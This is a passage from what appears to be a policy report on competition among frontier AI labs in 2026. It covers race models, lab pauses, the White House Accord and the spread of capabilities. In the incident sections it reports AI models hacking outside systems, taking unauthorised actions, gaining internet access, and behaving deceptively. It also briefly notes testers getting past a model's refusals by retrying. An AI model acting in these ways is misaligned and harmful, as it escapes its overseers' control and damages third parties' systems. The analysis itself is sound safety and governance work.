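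Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the profit rates from the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the boundaries to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At g = 0.05, the lower boundary is 0.95, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

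A pact is also easier to reach early. Systems that are already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so firms that wait for safety research to catch up give up growth and remain at risk. If the systems are too far ahead of that research, firms keep racing even under the pacing strategy. The model assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is, which no real developer does. But it also assumes that firms care only about their lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to society would pace more readily.

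### Hidden progress and thin trust

A threat to respond deters less if the response comes late. AI companies have internal models more capable than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, which is when rivals first see it. A firm that secretly races during a lag of length L gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

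The lag matters only when the hazard is in the middle range. In the example with boundaries of 0.5 and 1, the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and they can at every lag if it is above 1. At a constant hazard of 0.9, they can keep pacing if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. These units are long, since the firms discount a profit one unit away by 95%. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest workable lag falls to about 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work. Undeployed models carry no risk in this version, which is a serious omission if the danger includes a model escaping control inside the company.

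*Racing to Ruin* (2026), which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, gives a more complicated picture of monitoring. In this model, a firm that stops can't start again, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues while its unaware rival keeps racing.

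Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. In one example, each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detecting a stop takes three units of time on average, both firms can still stop on an agreed date, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. If detection takes one unit, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With faster detection, a firm loses little by racing past the agreed date to check whether its rival has really stopped, and since both reason this way, neither stops. Stopping first and waiting for the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units.

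In this example, the problem disappears if each firm thinks its rival is more than about 12% likely to be willing to stop. This threshold is low because racing in the example soon ends in disaster. Somewhat better monitoring could still do harm if rivals trust each other very little and the plan is for both to stop on the same day.

### How much a small lead counts

Rivals may also want to know how capable the others are. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge generally makes a race more dangerous, but in their model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let chance affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the probability of winning, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

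When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. The second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins. When luck matters more, a state gains little by cutting corners, so public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer. Public benchmarks of AI systems may therefore do good or harm, depending on how decisive the race is.

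An earlier version of the work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also considers races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more to everyone's safety, because each side relies on the other to be careful and because losers tend to be weaker competitors that have cut more corners.

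*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding when to use a risky technology. A laggard in this model waits until it has caught up with the leader if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. In the one-shot model by Roussel and colleagues, however, the laggard races.

### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on these forces. He follows three labs through a "takeoff" that starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A capability index F runs from 0 to 1 between these points. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The hazard per month is

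λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

- h(F) is the danger of having a system of capability F in use. It continues every month, even if research stops.
- k(F)·dF/dt is the danger of training stronger systems whose properties nobody knows yet. It is the danger per unit of new capability, k(F), multiplied by the speed of progress, dF/dt.
- e^(−S) is the protection from safety knowledge, S, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at any later capability level to 36% of what it would have been.

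When progress is slower, a lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it is also exposed to the hazard at that level for more months. If H is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
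| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row of the table contains assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the 50% himself. The other two rows are results showing what the labs would choose if they set one research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff. With no limit on delay, that share is so low that capability research almost stops.

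Gan attributes the gap between racing and the common rule to two causes. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard its research adds, because the rest falls on the other two labs. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, which an earlier lab is more likely to win. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers H by 0.083, while the three labs acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. Of the 0.083, impatience accounts for 0.0025, the uncounted hazard to the other labs for 0.005, and competition for the prize for 0.075.

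The contest and the labs' failure to count all the hazard from their own research multiply each other's effects, so the share due to the contest depends on which is removed first. If the contest disappeared first, 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability would close. If the labs first began to count all the hazard, the contest would account for only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe, taken from an outside forecast of AI takeover, and the average fell to 44%. The chances of catastrophe used in both runs are scenario inputs, so the model can't settle which cause matters more.

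Gan also set the strength of the contest without measuring it, adjusting it until racing labs chose to spend 50% on capability research. That happens when a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. The strength of the contest plays the same role as decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. But each lab chooses a fixed research share, so it can't make its restraint depend on what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down can bring about lasting restraint if its rival is ready to pace. Gan's figure therefore applies better to a unilateral pledge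 than to an offer backed by a credible threat to resume.

In this model, if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs would raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. A voluntary agreement that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, therefore doesn't slow the race in the model.

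Publication would do more in Gan's model. If all three labs published every capability finding immediately, they would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would vanish. Each lab's research would also add to a shared hazard and bring advanced AI forward equally for all of them, so each lab would weigh the danger against the benefit as the group would. The labs would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule. Gan calls this an ideal case, because real releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. His model also covers only the hazard of misalignment and leaves out what malicious users might do with the findings. His result applies to sharing the research itself, which goes much further than letting rivals see how capable a system is.

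The fit fails under some assumptions. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50% research an equilibrium. With the contest at its original strength, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff go to the maximum of 95%, so they still race, and faster. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the uncounted hazard would then push labs past 50% even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier, but the estimates are close enough to 11.8% to matter.

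### Cheaper computing power

Governments can influence a race without dictating how fast anyone moves, for instance by subsidising computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), using a one-shot model in which players divide the computing power they buy between performance and safety. They solve the model numerically for many sets of assumptions.

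When the players are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety if more capable systems are hard enough to make safe. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that every 1% gain in performance makes the system 1.5% less safe. A player that doubles the computing power it uses for both then lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by 16%. If each 1% gain in performance makes the system only 0.5% less safe, the same doubling raises the odds by 19%. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety can improve with scale, but nobody knows how much performance gains will reduce safety in future systems.

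A very large subsidy to the more careful developer reduces the risk of disaster, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can put safety first. This may fail if the developer wants better performance for its own sake and not just to win. A modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful often increases the risk, because its rivals cut corners on safety to keep up. In some cases, it is safer to subsidise the developer that worries less about disaster. That developer then feels less pressure to cut corners, while its more worried rival stays fairly careful anyway.

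### What the models agree on and what nobody has measured

Like most of the one-shot games, these models belong to the indirect route. Across them, a race is generally more dangerous when a small lead brings a large reward, and one developer's restraint generally achieves most when its rivals will respond with restraint. Their results on transparency differ. Seeing a rival's progress sooner helps firms that are pacing, but it can make closely matched rivals cut corners in a highly decisive race, and it can undo an agreed stop between firms that barely trust each other.

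In these models, a greater danger usually favours restraint, whereas in Tan's race the size of the danger made no difference. *Racing to Ruin* includes an exception, in which existing systems remain dangerous after everyone stops. Raising that danger by the same amount at every level of capability then makes firms race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

Nobody has measured how the hazard changes with capability or how quickly safety research reduces it. Gan estimated the effect of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety reviews would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were a quarter less productive than that, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to the 95% maximum, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 89%. The commercial value of a month's lead and the chance that a rival would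 really stop if others did are also unknown. Companies could estimate the value of a lead from their own sales, and they already know how long they keep new models to themselves. The hazard is much harder to estimate because nobody has seen a catastrophe of this kind.

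## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

In 2026, leading AI companies made several public decisions that allow a rough check on the race models. Some fit the claim that competition weakens safety. Others contradict the crudest version of that claim, that no company ever slows down alone. The decisions are mainly evidence about the indirect route, because the companies were mostly worried about systems that might misbehave.

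### Why nobody wants to stop alone

In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its precautions. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By June it had become the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The reasoning, according to a summary by Fudan University, is that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

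If Anthropic reasoned the same way in February, competition weakened one of its safety commitments, the clearest such case among the decisions of 2026. A conditional promise can give rivals a reason to hold back too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so it isn't always worse than an unconditional one. But Anthropic gave up the old promise before anyone had built a collective arrangement to replace it.

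In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI also backed the letter as a company, but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

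The signatories know the pressure first-hand, so their testimony deserves some weight. But people who preferred not to slow down and wanted a respectable reason might say the same thing. The signatories also don't name any test a company skipped or precaution it dropped, so their letter is evidence of pressure but not of its effects.

Axios and Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, both called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin (2026) wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This sounds more like a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company would do better by racing even if it were sure the other would slow down. But outsiders can't observe how much each company values winning,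 so they can't be sure which it is.

### How fast Anthropic is moving, and who can check

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos followed two months later, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Competition might shorten these gaps by squeezing out safety testing, but faster research shortens them too, so they are weak evidence that testing was skimped. Mythos is also an odd example of haste, because Axios describes it as still unreleased in April, when Anthropic revealed that the model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

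After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Mythos to human researchers and not to help from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as calling this its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

In May, the outside evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR had access to more evidence than the public did. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review, some results of internal monitoring and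 five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the published report.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

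Faster progress can make restraint harder to sustain, though it does not by itself mean less care. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with boundaries of 0.5 and 1, firms can settle into a slower pace only if the hazard is above 0.5. If their top speed doubled while safety research advanced at its old rate, racing would bring three times as much extra growth as before, and that boundary would rise to 1.5. A hazard of 0.9 would no longer be enough to sustain the slower pace. This may be too pessimistic, because AI could also speed up safety research.

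Anthropic had both a safety motive and a commercial one for the redactions, because publishing a faster way to do research could make the whole race more dangerous and would also narrow the company's lead. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. METR's access partly provides the outside monitoring that Fudenberg and Koh suggested, but Anthropic's rivals saw only what it was willing to publish.

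### Pauses, a shelved model and a delay

Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed five decisions to hold back some of their work. Nolan (2026) reported the first two in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI described its second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and Reuters covered its shelved model in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Amodei announced the last decision in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

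| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training | Two weeks | Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test |
| Anthropic, disclosed around 1 September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, in one of which a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test |
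| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Shelved | The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

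The three training pauses, which all followed incidents, show that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes slow down without waiting for its rivals. This counts against the crude claim that no company will slow down alone. The pauses are compatible with the subtler models, in which a leader slows down by itself once the hazard is high enough. If an AI system breaks into another company's computers, that is a good reason to raise one's estimate of the hazard.

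OpenAI's conduct before the pauses looks worse. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the pauses came only after executives had disregarded safety concerns. That would not prove competition was the cause, since executives can ignore warnings for other reasons.

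The pauses also left most of the business running. On 29 September, OpenAI presented new products, including a personal assistant, at its developer conference while training of its most capable models was still on hold. OpenAI probably sacrificed more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because it gave up a flagship release. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. But customers would not want such a model either, so OpenAI might have held it back even if it had cared only about sales. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

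Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model. This is better evidence of restraint because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

These steps may achieve very little. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and the delay does not bind its rivals. The estimate does not measure how much Anthropic was willing to give up, though. Starting a model six weeks late could cost a company a lot in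 lost sales while gaining the world little time. This imbalance is roughly what Gan's model predicts when a single lab holds back, and it gives companies a reason to want a common rule.

Some of the companies' changes involved more than waiting. Nolan reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's transfer of engineers runs counter to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' expectation that competition will shift resources from safety to speed.

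Both companies may have had motives besides safety. A company whose software breaks into someone else's systems has legal risks to consider. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and investors may dislike a company that can't contain its own products. Nolan thought the two seemed to be competing to look the most attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Such competition could improve safety, at least where outsiders can see it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But delaying a listing does not slow research, and Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

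The record is also lopsided, because companies announce their pauses but have no reason to announce the tests they didn't run. The report about ignored warnings at OpenAI came from journalists. Every frontier developer has rivals, so there is none working without competition to compare them with. Five decisions at two companies therefore show that competition has not ruled out restraint, but not whether it has made AI development less safe overall. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

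### Rivals acting together

The companies came closest to a joint position in mid-September, when Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow the rate at which the best models improve. Within 24 hours, Martin writes, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed. They spoke of pacing rather than an indefinite pause, which Martin attributes to a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually build whatever can be built. On that view, the most developers can do is slow progress enough for safeguards to catch up.

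Agreeing in public cost the companies little, though AI stocks fell that week. In a stag hunt, such a message can be enough to bring about cooperation if each side believes it. Martin found it unclear how the industry or the government would proceed. The call is evidence that the leaders see a shared danger, but only weak evidence that they will act on it.

Two weeks later they signed something. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also gives its formal title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls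 and audits that it asks of each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
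4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text, which Gan quotes, leaves legislation for later, when "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

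The Accord sets a common minimum for rivals, so if all six signatories keep to it, none loses ground to another by paying for auditors. But it doesn't change the reward for speed, and Gan's model suggests that this reward would cancel part of any benefit. If the audits made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept to their current pace, the chance of catastrophe in his main scenario would fall from 75% to 63%. But because speed would then be less dangerous, the labs would put more of their computing power into capability research, and the chance would fall only to 66%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that a pledge that relies on the words "believe" and "should" won't slow anyone down until the losses from safety failures exceed the gains from racing.

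### Objections to a joint slowdown

Competition law gives companies a reason, or an excuse, not to go further by themselves. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or on limits to what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models could look like such a limit. Even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, according to a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring that Gan cites. This may be why Anthropic, in the post that disclosed its summer pause, asked for a "lawful" mechanism for coordinated pacing.

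Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle than it looks. Under US Department of Justice guidance, officials judge qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting work by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan thinks the law could distinguish a standard for safety or the pace of research from an agreement on prices or output. In his model, labs that do less capability research have more computing power left to serve customers, whereas cartels usually restrict supply. But customers would also wait longer for better AI models, and Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether they would be better off. Gan does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

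Another objection is that the leading companies want rules that would protect them. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage, for example by supporting requirements that only large firms can afford. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that critics raised this objection to the July letter almost immediately. They also accused the signatories of being naive about China and of asking the US government to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself.

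David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had praised the voluntary Accord as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. When Amodei proposed binding legislation in November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The plan included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

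The charge that AI companies support regulation to hold back competitors is hard to test, because a company with honest motives could support the same law. Examining a proposal's details may be more informative than examining its author's motives. Costly assessments required of every developer would burden small entrants most. A waiting period between very strong models would first restrict the companies that have them, including Anthropic, though it could also stop a challenger from quickly overtaking them.

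Other critics think Anthropic has restrained itself too little. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic dropped in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 of them, according to the Center's count in *AISN #86* (2026).

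A company that warns about a race while running in it may be sincere, since the race models predict that a firm that is truly afraid would act the same way. But the statement meant that carrying on as before would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, shortly before its planned stock-market listing. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the delay to the next training run. No public evidence shows that the statement influenced the decision, but the timing makes it harder to attribute the delay to concern about safety alone.

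## How capabilities spread from the first developer to others

If one developer slows down, the time this gains for everyone depends on how soon another can match what it has already built. Followers rarely have to discover everything themselves, because they can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers, steal its files, or wait until the same training run costs a tenth as much. Some developers also give their models away. The lag is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. By most measures from 2026, the best freely downloadable models were three to seven months behind the best closed ones.

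### Ideas and people

Methods spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Sometimes rivals start working on something simply because they learn it is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sees a repeating cycle in which one laboratory takes the lead with a new approach and the others work out what it did and catch up.

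A developer that learns of a rival's method still has to make it work. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept advancing. Much of the know-how is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and seldom write it down. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still spend much more on computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need to find out what works.

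Companies can slow the spread through this channel by publishing less and paying researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The channel helps followers, but it also helps the richest companies, which read other developers' papers and hire their researchers.

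### Weights, released or stolen

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Recipients don't have to train the model themselves. They usually don't get the training data or code, so they have a working model but not the developer's method for building the next one.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. After release, the developer also can't watch for abuse, ban users or repair the copies people have already downloaded. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training when it is released, but users can often undo it, and sometimes they don't need to. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models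 on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests in which DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

Anyone who receives a copy of a model still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Even at one byte each, these parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to account for most misuse of the largest open models.

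Renting time on someone else's machines lowers that barrier. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack at about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai), and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models. Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Running thousands of copies at once is still expensive.

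Keeping the weights closed is the only reliable way for a developer to block this channel, and companies keep changing their minds about whether to do so. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 Meta seemed to be moving away from them. Baidu, a Chinese company, moved toward open models after DeepSeek's success. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that a major US laboratory had returned to open weights and that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

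Stealing a model's weights has much the same result as releasing them, except that the thief may keep them to itself. The thief would still need the hardware to run the model, and wouldn't get the know-how behind it without stealing that too. The main defences are strict limits on who can access the weights and on how much data can leave the servers that hold them. A successful theft could almost eliminate a rival's lag, and public measurements wouldn't show it.

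### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. The developer asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) can be enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

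Larger models pick up more of the original model's ability through distillation. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI tentatively guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. The follower still needs a capable starting model and a lot of trial-and-error training, which copied answers can't replace. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than on other work, which would make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

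A leading developer can block distillation by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to chosen customers. Governments can restrict access too. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. An order like this denies foreign rivals the answers they would train on, but it also cuts off allies and paying customers.

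Restricting distillation might not hold the strongest followers back for long. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, judged that distillation from US models contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, which it called clearly the strongest open model ever released. It credited Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and training environments. This is an outsider's judgement, but it suggests that at least one follower no longer depends much on distillation.

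### Chips and the controls on them

A follower can do little with other developers' ideas without chips. In October 2022, the US government imposed export controls on the most powerful chips for training language models and on chipmaking equipment, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Chinese developers still have far less computing power than American ones. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

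Chinese companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services, and China may eventually make enough of its own. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, partly because of the controls, and is less certain about what happens after that. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap may be "actually widening".

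New training methods could make controls harder to enforce. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two methods that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company spreads a training run over several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips over the internet with no central coordinator. Both benefit from algorithms that reduce communication between machines, often by a factor of up to 500. During the training of INTELLECT-1, an early model built over the internet, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. By mid-2025, such projects had trained models with about 10 billion parameters, but these did worse on benchmarks than other models of similar size.

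These methods change where a follower can keep its chips but not how many it needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant. Rules that depend on spotting large training runs are more vulnerable to them. A developer could split a run among several cloud providers so that no part looks large enough to attract attention. And if a network had no owner, a government would have nobody it could order to shut it down.

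### Falling costs help followers and leaders

Even if nothing leaked, followers would eventually match today's models because training keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost to cheaper chips and better algorithms. Training a program to label the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the amount needed for this task halved about every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, from $1,000 to about $6.

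Savings like these have two effects. Suppose the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls to a tenth. A capability that used to cost $1 billion now costs $100 million, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A developer that still spends $1 billion now gets performance that would have cost $10 billion, which they call the *performance effect*. The biggest spenders will therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and those capabilities will then spread to others.

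The leading developer's advantage grows if the developer raises its spending faster than its rivals, as the largest developers have done in the past, or keeps its best algorithms secret. The advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more barely improves the results.

Ordinary improvements in efficiency probably don't explain how closely other developers follow the first. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took less than a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities less than six months after GPT-5's release. If algorithms improved only as fast as those for image recognition did, a tenfold reduction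 in computing power would take about two and a half years. Algorithms for language models may have improved faster, but copied methods, distillation and tuning to the benchmarks could all account for some of the difference.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines the follower's own work with what it learns from the leader:

follower's progress = own research + δ × gap

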